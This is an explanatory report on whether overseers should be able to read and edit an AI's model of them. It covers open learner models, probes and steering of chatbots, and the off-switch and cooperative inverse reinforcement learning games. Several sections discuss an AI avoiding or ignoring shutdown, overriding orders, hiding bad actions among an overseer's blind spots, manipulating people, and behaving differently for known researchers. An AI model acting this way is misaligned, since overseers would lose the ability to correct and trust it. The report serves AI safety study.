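# Should an AI's Model of Its Overseer Be Inspectable by That Overseer?

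## What is an AI's model of its overseer, and what would it mean to inspect it?

An AI assistant that adapts its answers to the person it serves works from some picture of what that person knows and wants, and perhaps of their age or how likely they are to notice a mistake. Researchers call this picture a user model. It can be a line of text on a settings page or exist only as numbers inside the neural network that produces the answers. Designers of tutoring software were already arguing in the 1990s about whether the people in charge of an AI system should be able to see and change its user model.

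In one example from *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), a student asked a chatbot for everything about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling, two methods an operating system uses to decide which program runs next. The student rated their own knowledge as expert. Park and colleagues had a language model (a neural network that predicts and writes text) judge the student's level from the wording alone. It classified the student as "Novice", with the explanation that someone who asks for everything probably wants a general overview. When the researchers added a record of the student's typing, which was quick and had few corrections on the technical terms, the classification changed to "Expert".

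Suppose an everyday assistant makes the text-only mistake and acts on it. It gives the student a short, simple answer and leaves out the harder material without explaining why. The student can't tell it apart from an assistant that has little to offer on scheduling.

User ratings give developers a reason to keep building assistants that guess a user's level of expertise. Park and colleagues collected 1,270 queries from 40 students, who rated answers pitched at their self-reported level 4.36 out of 5 on average, against 3.71 for unadjusted answers. In a follow-up with 16 of the same students, answers pitched at the level the system had guessed also scored higher than unadjusted ones (3.98 against 3.59). The students rated their own expertise and satisfaction, so these results don't show whether they understood the adjusted answers better.

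### Who the overseer is

The student is an overseer in a modest way. An overseer is any person or body entitled to direct, correct or evaluate an AI system. This includes the user, the business or institution that deploys the assistant, and the developer that trained it. They want different things from the user model. For example, when a university runs the assistant on a course website, the student wants a full answer, the university may prefer that beginners get hints, and the developer wants to know whether the network models users inaccurately across thousands of such conversations.

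An AI system can also form a picture of its developer, or of the people who test it. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, includes the logged-in user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this address and a short memory file to present Claude models with 280 identities, some of them well-known AI researchers. When the supposed user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 reported about 5 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would. The average shift across famous AI people was only 1.4 points. The models' reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials, so a safety researcher may well, like the student, be treated differently without being told.

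Most of the research concerns ordinary users. Developers differ from them mainly in access, since developers can study the network's internal numbers, while users see only the text it produces.

### Explicit and latent models

In the older literature, a user model was explicit by definition. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, described it as any "individual, dynamic and explicit model the system holds about the user". An explicit model is stored in a form people can read, such as a text profile or a list of remembered facts. The assistant in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) builds one deliberately. It asks the user questions, fills in a written form with the replies, and estimates the user's level from that form before answering. If the student had used such an assistant, the word "novice" would at least have been written in a file.

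A latent model has no such file. No engineer wrote it down, and it exists only in a neural network's internal activity or in the numbers the network learned during training. Researchers at Anthropic trace its origin to text prediction, because to continue a web forum discussion, a network has to simulate the participants, including their goals and writing styles. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers also encourage latent models when they train assistants on human ratings, because answers that suit the rater earn higher ratings.

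It also matters whether the assistant has stored a fact about the user or is inferring it during the conversation. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The assistant quotes the rate against the euro because it has inferred that the user is French, though nobody has saved a note of this. Such inferences can change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked a language model's internal estimate of the user's age as one user replaced another, and the estimate typically caught up within about one turn. A stored note ("beginner in operating systems") stays until someone removes it. That can be a problem, since Park and colleagues' participants revised their view of their own expertise up and down within a single session.

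Real systems mix explicit and latent information about a person. In the Claude Code experiments, the e-mail address and the memory file were explicit, and anyone could read them. What the network associated with the name was latent. Given a name and a professional background, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific public achievements for 61 to 71 percent of the famous users. Someone who opened the memory file would have found a name and an employer but none of those achievements.

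### Reading, editing and verifying

People who call a user model "inspectable" may mean that someone can read it, edit it, or verify that the model on display is the one the assistant uses. Terms vary even in the field with the longest experience, the study of open learner models, which are a tutoring system's estimates of a student that the student may look at. *Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) reserves "inspectable" for models that the learner can view but not alter. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) calls much the same arrangement "scrutable", a word that other researchers use for something more demanding. It is safest to use "inspectable" only for the ability to read the model, and to name editing and verification separately.

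If the student's assistant gained a panel that read "Your level: novice", the student could read the model and would have a likely explanation for the thin answers. Without an edit button, the student couldn't correct the label. The panel would also be weak evidence about the assistant, because the assistant's maker might have filled it from a separate classifier that has no effect on the answers.

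A system can just as easily allow editing without reading. The assistant might offer a box for standing instructions, where the student writes "treat me as an expert in operating systems" without ever learning what the assistant had assumed before. The instruction may work, but it may also conflict with what the network infers from the student's next loosely worded question, and the student has no way to tell which is shaping the answers.

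An auditor could verify on the student's behalf that a hidden profile governs the answers, without the student reading or editing it. The auditor would change "novice" to "expert" in the profile, ask the same questions again, check that the answers become longer and harder, and tell the student the result.

Verification is the easiest of these to forget, since a panel with a working edit button feels complete. Susan Bull and Judy Kay's list of design questions for open learner models, which Conati and colleagues reproduce, includes how closely the display matches the underlying model. Ensuring that match is largely a matter of honest engineering when the system runs on an explicit profile, but if the model is latent, someone has to extract it from the network first.

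### How researchers get at a latent model

As a neural network processes a sentence, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every word, and if the network has classified the student as a novice, that classification has to be encoded somewhere in them.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one such attribute. Researchers collect many conversations with known novices and known experts, record the activations $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for novices and near 0 for experts, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and a new conversation counts as "novice" to the extent that its activations point that way. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports such directions for key user attributes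 in several chatbots whose weights are public.

A probe can succeed just by picking up on the wording of a message. Viégas (2024), a computer scientist at Harvard, illustrated this worry in a talk with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", from which a probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The probe may have found what the network assumes about the user, which would be evidence of a world model, or it may only have detected a word associated with wealth, which would suggest what she calls a word model.

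Steering helps separate the two. The researcher changes the activations as the network runs, for instance by replacing $h$ with $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, and checks whether the answers change as predicted. If a push away from "novice" makes the explanation of scheduling longer and more technical, the direction plays some part in producing answers. If the answers don't change, the probe was probably detecting vocabulary.

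Probes need a separate training run for each attribute, and the researcher has to think of the attribute in advance. A decoder avoids this. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second language model on the first model's activations, paired with questions and answers about them, so that people can ask in plain words what the activations contain. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) forces the activations through a short list of active concepts before the decoder answers, and people can check those concepts independently. But a decoder is itself a language model, so it can produce a fluent description with no basis in the activations.

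So a reading from any of these tools needs a check, and Choi and colleagues spell one out. They start from the assistant's revealed belief, meaning what it appears to assume about a person, judged from how it answers later questions. After a conversation $x$ they append follow-up questions that call for the attribute without naming it. For the student, these might be requests for a textbook or for help with a faulty scheduler. Another language model judges what each reply takes for granted about the user, and the judgements together give $A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$. The tool's own reading of the activations is $\hat{A}(h(x))$. It has to pass two tests:

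- Consistency: $\hat{A}(h(x))$ should match $A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$.
- Control: if researchers change the activations so that the reading moves from "novice" to "expert", the assistant's later replies should move too.

The reading has to match the assistant's model of the student, even if that model is mistaken. The student is an expert, at least by their own account, but a tool that returned "expert" would misreport the assistant's model and wouldn't help an overseer find out why the answers are short. Choi and colleagues caution that a reading can pass both tests without being the network's "true" representation of the user, and they allow that there may be no such well-defined thing. They settle for predicting behaviour, including behaviour after an intervention. That seems enough for most purposes of oversight, provided the follow-up questions resemble the situations the overseer cares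 about.

### From scrutable profiles to the Latent Mirror

Judy Kay of the University of Sydney did much to develop the idea that people should be able to question a system's model of them. She explained it with an imaginary reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper chooses stories for her. Jane wonders why she keeps getting items about Flipper films. Kay argues that Jane should be able to open the part of the model that records her taste for them and trace it to its sources, such as her own favourable ratings or her orders from an online film service.

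Kay, in *Learner Control*, calls a learner model scrutable when its owner can see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions. Many tutoring systems of the time had a "skillometer", a row of bars showing the student's progress, which Kay thought was a good first step but gave only limited access. She wanted to go further because people have a claim to control information about themselves and can spot errors when a system infers too much from too little, and because programmers take more care when they know the user will look. She also wanted learners to run what-if experiments, almost the same as the auditor's test, in which they change the model to describe a far more knowledgeable student and see how the teaching changes.

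Kay saw that giving learners access to their profiles might not be enough. A learner who finds an entry for "minuend" in a mathematics profile can't do much with it unless the system also explains the word. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization of AH?* describes a similar problem with an early scrutable tutor. In an evaluation, users couldn't scrutinise how the tutor adapted to them, and its designers completely rebuilt the explanations.

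All of these systems had a profile that somebody had designed, but chatbots do not. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes how Fernanda Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in 2023 what to wear to a formal work event. Portuguese usually forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed, and ChatGPT chose the masculine and suggested a suit. When she proposed a dress, it switched to the feminine. Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg then began to wonder what else the chatbot was guessing in languages whose grammar doesn't reveal such guesses.

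The essay *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars do, with live readings of the network's model of the user and its model of itself. The latter, called the System Model, might show whether the network is writing fiction or fact. The proposal rests on the conjectures that networks contain interpretable models of this kind and that simplified readings of them would help users. Viégas and Wattenberg called the argument "tentative and untested" and had run no user studies.

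Viégas and Wattenberg's original proposal is more open about its difficulties than many later ones. A programming assistant might hold an accurate estimate of the programmer's skill, which some people would find reassuring to see and others would find insulting. Readings would sometimes be unstable, though Viégas and Wattenberg count this in favour of showing them, because the instability would warn users that the system has no consistent model of them. They also ask whether a network could learn to fool the device that extracts the readings, but do not answer. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard built in their own laboratory, as evidence that the plan is feasible. It also puts more weight on controls that let users steer the system as well as watch it.

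*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys eleven interfaces that expose the insides of neural networks. Only three were meant for lay users, and only TalkTuner dealt with information about the user. The paper then describes the most ambitious version so far, an imagined application called the Latent Mirror, for an assistant that someone has used for months or years. In the example, the user notices that the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks, and asks why. The Latent Mirror searches the past conversations, finds internal features that recur when such suggestions appear, and offers the interpretation that the assistant has inferred a chronic health condition. It also shows the passage responsible, where the user once mentioned a symptom in passing. The user can suppress the feature and compare the new suggestions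 with the old ones, or permanently change the profile.

Most of this, including the trail back to the evidence and the what-if experiment, is already in Kay's example of Jane. But the Latent Mirror would draw its profile from the network's activations, so every step depends on tools that are still unreliable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that steering often has side effects on unrelated behaviour and that some features don't lie along a single direction. Nobody has built the Latent Mirror yet, but if somebody does, it will hold a readable account of an illness the user never disclosed. Huang and colleagues warn that the company running the assistant could use it to target advertising.

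## Why might oversight depend on seeing the model?

Kay argued for opening the model mainly on the grounds that people have a claim to information about themselves and can spot mistakes in it. Game theory gives another reason. When an AI system is trying to work out what its overseer wants, the most useful thing the overseer can do next depends on what the system has concluded so far. An overseer who can't see that conclusion may teach the wrong thing or stop teaching too early.

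Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the theory behind this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act, assumes that the person is acting efficiently, and infers the person's goal. That assumption rules out teaching, because someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't stop to show a watching robot where the spare coffee is.

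### A game with a hidden goal

In the cooperative version, a human and a robot (meaning any AI system) play a game with a shared reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state of the world $s$, both players' actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. Both players know the prior, the probability of each possible $\theta$ at the start, and each sees everything the other does. As the human acts, the robot updates its belief $b(\theta)$.

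Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the robot can do as well as possible with strategies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, plus the goal $\theta$ in the human's case. So a human with the same goal in the same state may need to act differently if the robot's belief is different.

In the office-supplies example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02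 to gain 4.1, but she has reason to do so only if she knows how the robot will interpret her choice.

In this theory, the human doesn't need a display of the robot's belief because she can calculate it. She knows the prior, has seen the same actions as the robot and knows how the robot reasons. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues call her a "full information agent" in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and they use that property to exponentially reduce the computation needed to solve the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution treats both players as if someone could program them with a coordinated strategy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

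Real overseers have far less than full information. An engineer who wrote the prior by hand would know it, but a chatbot learns its starting assumptions about people in training, and neither its user nor its developer can look them up. A readable model would let them see these assumptions, which the theory treats as known.

### Teaching without seeing the belief

Suppose an assistant buys parts for a workshop, and its overseer cares more about speed than low cost. The assistant initially gives this a probability of 10%, or odds of 1:9. The overseer then sends signals, such as asking for express delivery. Someone who prefers speed is three times as likely to send each signal as someone who prefers to save money. By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds by three, so they go from 1:9 to 3:9, then 9:9, then 27:9.

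The overseer doesn't know about the sceptical prior and imagines that the assistant began with an open mind, at even odds.

| Signals sent | Assistant's belief that speed matters more | Overseer's guess at that belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% |

After sending one signal, the overseer thinks the assistant has understood and stops. If the assistant switches to the faster supplier only when it thinks speed is probably the priority, it needs three signals, so it keeps buying the cheap parts. An overseer who could see that the assistant put the chance that speed was the priority at 25% would send two more.

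The overseer could also watch the purchases and repeat the request when a slow delivery arrives. Most people do this now, and it may be enough for cheap, reversible decisions. But the assistant buys the same parts at 10%, 25% and 50%, so the overseer can't tell from the purchases whether the signal had any effect. If the first decision is expensive, there may be no chance to correct it.

Sometimes a signal has no effect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is optimal under both of two goals, a robot that interprets actions literally may be unable to raise its confidence in the true one past a certain point. Suppose the true goal has $k$ optimal actions, the rival goal has $m \geq k$, and the human takes an action that is optimal under both. A perfectly rational human picks that action with probability $1/k$ under the true goal and $1/m$ under the rival,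 so the odds in favor of the true goal rise by a factor of $m/k$. If $k = m$, the odds don't change. If an overseer orders from a supplier that is both the fastest and the cheapest, the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers speed or a low price, even if her reasons are clear to her.

The overseer may also not know how the robot interprets their signals. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards either a notepad or a marker. The person knows which object they want but not which joystick movement the robot associates with each object, so they can't choose the most efficient movement. If the person could see the robot's belief about their goal before and after each movement, they could work out the convention by trial.

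Experiments with robots give some support to this, although the tasks are simple and the teachers are ordinary people rather than developers. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a robot learning to sort objects looked towards the bin where it expected the teacher to put the next object. This improved teachers' estimates of what the robot had learned, changed how they taught and made the robot more accurate. The robot's gaze can also help a teacher judge when to stop, which is the decision the workshop overseer got wrong.

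*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) compared two ways for a robot to ask about a person's preferences. A robot that picks whichever question is most informative often asks about options far from what it has already learned, which can make it look confused when it isn't. The other robot chose questions that would be informative but also show what it had learned. Participants found that these questions did show this, and the two robots didn't differ significantly in how well they learned (p = .233). *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports similar benefits from experiments by Sena and Howard, where telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations reduced their mental effort and made their teaching more focused.

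Some recent work drops the assumption that the human responds to the robot's belief. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales these games up from about ten possible goals to roughly $10^{400}$. For simplicity, its simulated human considers only the state and the goal, not the history of the interaction. The paper cites the 2016 results as showing that some optimal human strategy has this form, but this seems to conflict with the 2016 theorem, in which the human's strategy also depends on the robot's belief. Such a human couldn't decide to stop after the third signal unless the state recorded the first two, and wouldn't benefit from a display of the robot's belief.

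Letting the overseer edit the belief looks sensible for a plain preference like speed over cost. In the workshop, she could set "prefers speed" to 100% and send three fewer signals. Under the theory, however, an edit has no special authority. It is one more human action, and the assistant has to decide how much it reveals about $\theta$. These games also exist because people can't correctly write down everything they want; if they could, a programmer would simply enter it. For goals that people find hard to put into words, the argument favours reading the belief and then teaching by example.

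### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

An AI system has to make assumptions about both what its overseer wants and how the overseer behaves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the cooperative game to chat assistants and treats these separately. It describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language, which would make the assistant's beliefs about them easy to display. It also uses a fixed model of how users with each intention behave, and the help the assistant calculates is optimal only if that model is right.

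The assumption about behaviour matters most when the AI has to decide whether to let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with a proposed action of uncertain value $U$ to the human. It can go ahead, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. If the human allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

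$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action only if it is good. Waiting for the human's decision then never leaves the robot worse off, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good. The robot permits oversight because the human's decision gives it useful information about the action. It would have no such reason if it thought the human pressed the switch at random.

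Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. Going ahead yields $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. If the overseer misjudges both good and bad actions at a rate $e$, deferring yields $0.8(1-e) - 0.2e = 0.8 - e$ on average. The AI defers only if it believes that $0.8 - e > 0.6$, which means $e$ is below 0.2.

Suppose the overseer errs 5% of the time, but the AI believes the figure is 25%. The AI then values deferring at 0.55, less than the 0.6 it expects from going ahead, so it goes ahead. The true value of deferring was 0.75. The overseer would have wanted to see the 25% estimate beforehand, but may have had no sign of it. More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$ (above one half) and the overseer's error rate is $e$, going ahead yields $2p - 1$ and deferring yields $p - e$. The AI therefore defers when it believes $e < 1 - p$, meaning that the overseer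 makes fewer mistakes than it would make by acting. An AI that believes $e = 0.25$ will defer on an action it thinks 70% likely to be good and go ahead with one it thinks 80% likely, so months of deferring on less certain actions wouldn't warn anyone that it will go ahead with more certain ones.

As the AI becomes more confident in an action, it consults the overseer less, even if its estimate of her error rate stays the same. She therefore needs to see both its confidence and that estimate. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, allow for a human with limited rationality and still find that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. A single rate doesn't fully describe real human errors, but a display could still be short. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows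 that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Letting the overseer edit the model is harder to justify here. An overseer who could set $e$ to zero would get an AI that always waits, which can be a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The car also shouldn't let the toddler set its estimate of the toddler's reliability. Adults, too, have a motive to overrate themselves, which is part of the wider problem of people gaming models they can see.

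A developer might still set $e$ low on purpose and accept a lower payoff. If the true error rate is 0.3, an AI that always defers earns 0.5 in the example, when it could have earned 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from. Setting $e$ low would give up little to protect against an error in the AI's own figure of 0.8, which is what an overseer has least reason to trust. But this is a single design decision for all users, unlike an edit button on each person's profile.

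Being able to read the model doesn't guarantee more deference. In the original off-switch game, the human knows the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the AI private information and shows that under the best joint strategy it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Extra communication never lowers the expected shared reward, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less often, because it lets the players reach outcomes that require the AI to defer selectively. A panel showing a few of the AI's beliefs is a limited channel. It could improve results while making the AI harder to stop, and an overseer who values control for its own sake should know that before asking for one.

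There may also be no error rate to read. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, with no built-in uncertainty about the human's goals. The off-switch game is a special case. Language models are probably closer to the AI in *The Oversight Game* than to the calculating robot, since developers train them to ask for permission rather than program them to estimate $e$. A model trained this way might still have some latent estimate of its overseer's competence, but experiments would be needed to determine whether that estimate affects its decision to ask.

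### When the model of the human is wrong

The argument so far assumes that the AI knows which things the human might care about, but not how much each one matters. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when that assumption is false. In its simulations, a human gives a robot a series of orders. After each order, the robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate, whether or not it was the one ordered. When the human makes mistakes and the robot's model is sound, this robot eventually does better than one that follows every order, because it disobeys the bad ones.

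A robot whose model lacks a feature the human cares about disobeys too often, and can end up doing worse than if it had obeyed. Suppose the workshop assistant considers only speed and cost, and assumes that people prefer fast, cheap deliveries. The overseer orders from a supplier that is slower and more expensive but has a better safety record. No weights on speed and cost can explain this choice, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and overrides it. Adding irrelevant features to a robot's model makes it more obedient, and it still eventually learns the right preferences.

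An overseer who opened this assistant's model of them would see two rows, speed and cost, and might notice that safety was missing. This is a good reason to show overseers the model's structure as well as its current values. It is also the best argument in this literature for letting them edit the model, provided they can add rows. If they could only adjust speed and cost, the model would still leave out safety.

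The robot's estimate of how often the human errs can also be wrong. Milli and colleagues show that this can change the actions of the optimal robot, which averages over all the preferences it thinks the human might have. A simpler robot, which acts only on the most likely set of preferences, chooses the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, as long as the errors follow the standard pattern in which worse mistakes are rarer. Displaying the simpler robot's assumed error rate would therefore distract the overseer.

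Milli and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require showing anyone the robot's model. The robot obeys unconditionally for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations) and counts how many of the orders it would have followed if each had been its only evidence of what the person wants. A robot with an adequate list of features should have followed nearly all of them. If the count is lower, the robot probably lacks a feature, and it continues to obey.

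Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the test relies on other parts of the system that may also be broken. For example, a robot might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one and give both the same label. It watches the human choose the good action, predicts the label correctly each time and passes the test. But when it acts for itself, it always does the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders forever despite having predicted every label correctly. A display that used the robot's own labels wouldn't reveal the problem either.

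Carey's main example is a programming error. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, making the AI value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty AI takes the risk whatever the human orders, because it expects 2 or 54. The bug coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of games and loses 50 each time. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the maximum win of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it.

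In this example, the AI's belief about the human can be perfectly accurate even though the AI is faulty, so someone who read "$\theta = 1$, probability 99%" would be wrongly reassured. Editing the belief wouldn't help, since the faulty AI prefers the risky action under either value. The auditor's test from the previous section would catch the bug. When the auditor tells the AI that $\theta$ is 0 and then that it is 1, a sound AI switches from the risky action to the safe one, while the faulty AI chooses the risky action both times.

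Carey's own remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough to check rigorously, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong about the human. In the example, an AI with a hard-wired response to the shutdown order earns 0.9 on average. The guarantee fails if the AI can avoid situations where it would receive the order, and Carey didn't find a satisfactory fix. Still, this is a case for a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reading or editing the AI's beliefs.

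The gap between what a system believes and what it pursues has become more important as language models have improved. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalled worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people value such things. Current models do know this, but she now worries that developers train them on a reward learned from human feedback, which may differ from what the models know people want. A model that understands the difference has an incentive to hide what it is doing.

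Dragan recommends considering a full range of possible rewards instead of settling on one best guess, but warns that this won't correct systematically biased feedback. Her argument implies that an accurate model of the overseer is weak evidence that an AI will behave well. Inspection would be valuable for finding an AI that takes an action despite believing its overseer disapproves of it. This requires someone to read the belief and compare it with what the AI does.

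### Whether to model people at all

Everything above concerns who else may inspect an AI's model of its overseer, on the assumption that the AI should have one. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, questioned that assumption. They asked researchers to put more effort into powerful systems that know as little about people as possible.

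Kumar and Garrabrant's central argument is that audits can become less reliable when an AI models the people checking its work. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people check its plans on invented cities before using it on the real one. The plans look good and come with persuasive supporting evidence. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the people checking, this is decent evidence that the plans are good. If it has also learned what people approve of, some of its effort may have gone into making the plans look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers, where a higher score becomes weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

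Some of this pressure exists even when the system has no model of people. Developers who reject every design that looks wrong, and keep adjusting the system until one looks right, are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this effect is weaker because it operates once per round of debugging rather than constantly inside the system.

They also worry that if a bug such as Carey's sign error reverses a goal, a system built around human preferences could do more harm than one built around abstract puzzles. And a system with a good account of human psychology has most of what it needs to manipulate people. The error rate $e$ in the deferral example illustrates how close the helpful and manipulative uses of such knowledge are. An AI that knows which mistakes its overseer tends to miss can helpfully defer to her on the others, or hide bad actions among the mistakes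 she misses. This report later discusses experiments on whether AI systems hide bad actions this way.

This argument applies most strongly to evaluators, who want the AI to know as little about them as possible, whereas a user usually benefits when the assistant knows her better. Zhong and colleagues found that a Claude model reported lower confidence when it took its user for a well-known Anthropic researcher, which is a small sign that behaviour varies with the person asking. An evaluator who accepted Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would want to read the AI's model of her to confirm that it was empty, but would have no reason to edit it, except perhaps to delete it entirely.

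Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list the difficulties. It is hard to tell a system what to do without referring to what people want, and even a transport problem contains information about passengers. They don't regard their arguments as decisive.

Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, disagreed in the comments, and he and Garrabrant debated the question in a public conversation announced as *scott and rohin doublecrux on ai with human models* (2021). (In a double crux, each side looks for the point that would change its mind.) Shah mainly argued that avoiding human models would rule out human oversight of how an AI thinks. When people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, their judgements contain information about them, and the system will learn from it. Shah thought this kind of oversight could make AI a good deal safer, so losing it would be a serious drawback of keeping the AI ignorant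 of people.

Their views moved closer during the conversation. Garrabrant argued that overseeing a system gives it rich information about people even when its task doesn't. Shah restated this as a difference between feedback on results, which can be fairly independent of people, and feedback on reasoning, which can't. He said he hadn't appreciated the point when they began. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans (a number he admitted he made up), but would add very little for a sales or marketing system, because the task itself already provides so much. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering where possible, but thought a path with hardly any human modelling was very unlikely to succeed.

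Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019. He now put most weight on what people can detect when they look inside a system. He thought it might be possible, with years of work, to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he had almost no hope of telling whether a system was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about this, which explained much of their remaining disagreement.

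If Garrabrant is right, reading the model is still useful for detecting when a physics system starts to represent its overseers, but it is much less useful for a chat assistant, which has to represent its users to do its job. If Shah is right, reading can do more, but each time people use what they read to correct the system's reasoning, they teach it a little more about themselves. Editing the model does this most directly, because an overseer who corrects her own profile gives the AI the right information about her and shows that she checks the profile.

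## Can the model inside a language model be read?

The robots in these games hold their beliefs about people as probabilities, which a programmer could print on a screen. A chatbot's model of its user consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and researchers have to work out which ones matter. When a conversation contains clear clues, they can usually tell what the chatbot assumes about its user's gender or age group, and they can change its answers by changing that assumption. Results on real conversations are much weaker. Researchers have also done far less work on the beliefs an overseer would most want to see, such as how often the AI expects her to be wrong.

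### What a probe picks up

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot whose weights Meta had released. The probes provided live readings of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status for TalkTuner, the dashboard prototype from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory.

The researchers couldn't find enough real conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 in which the simulated user was, for example, an older adult or a man. GPT-4 then classified the attribute from each transcript. It agreed with the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't infer education unless the user stated it outright.

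To take a reading, the researchers added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation and applied the probe to the activations at the last word. They also trained "control probes" on the activations at the end of the user's last message.

For the steering test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they pushed the model's activations towards each of two contrasting values, such as female and male, and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the values. Guessing would be right half the time.

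| Attribute | Reading probes: accuracy | Reading probes: steering success | Control probes: accuracy | Control probes: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse than the reading probes at predicting labels but better at steering the answers, so the direction that best predicts a label need not be the one that most influences the answers. If a dashboard uses reading probes for its display and control probes for its buttons, a user who corrects her age is adjusting a different direction from the one used to display it.

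Some effects of steering were hard to foresee. When someone asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

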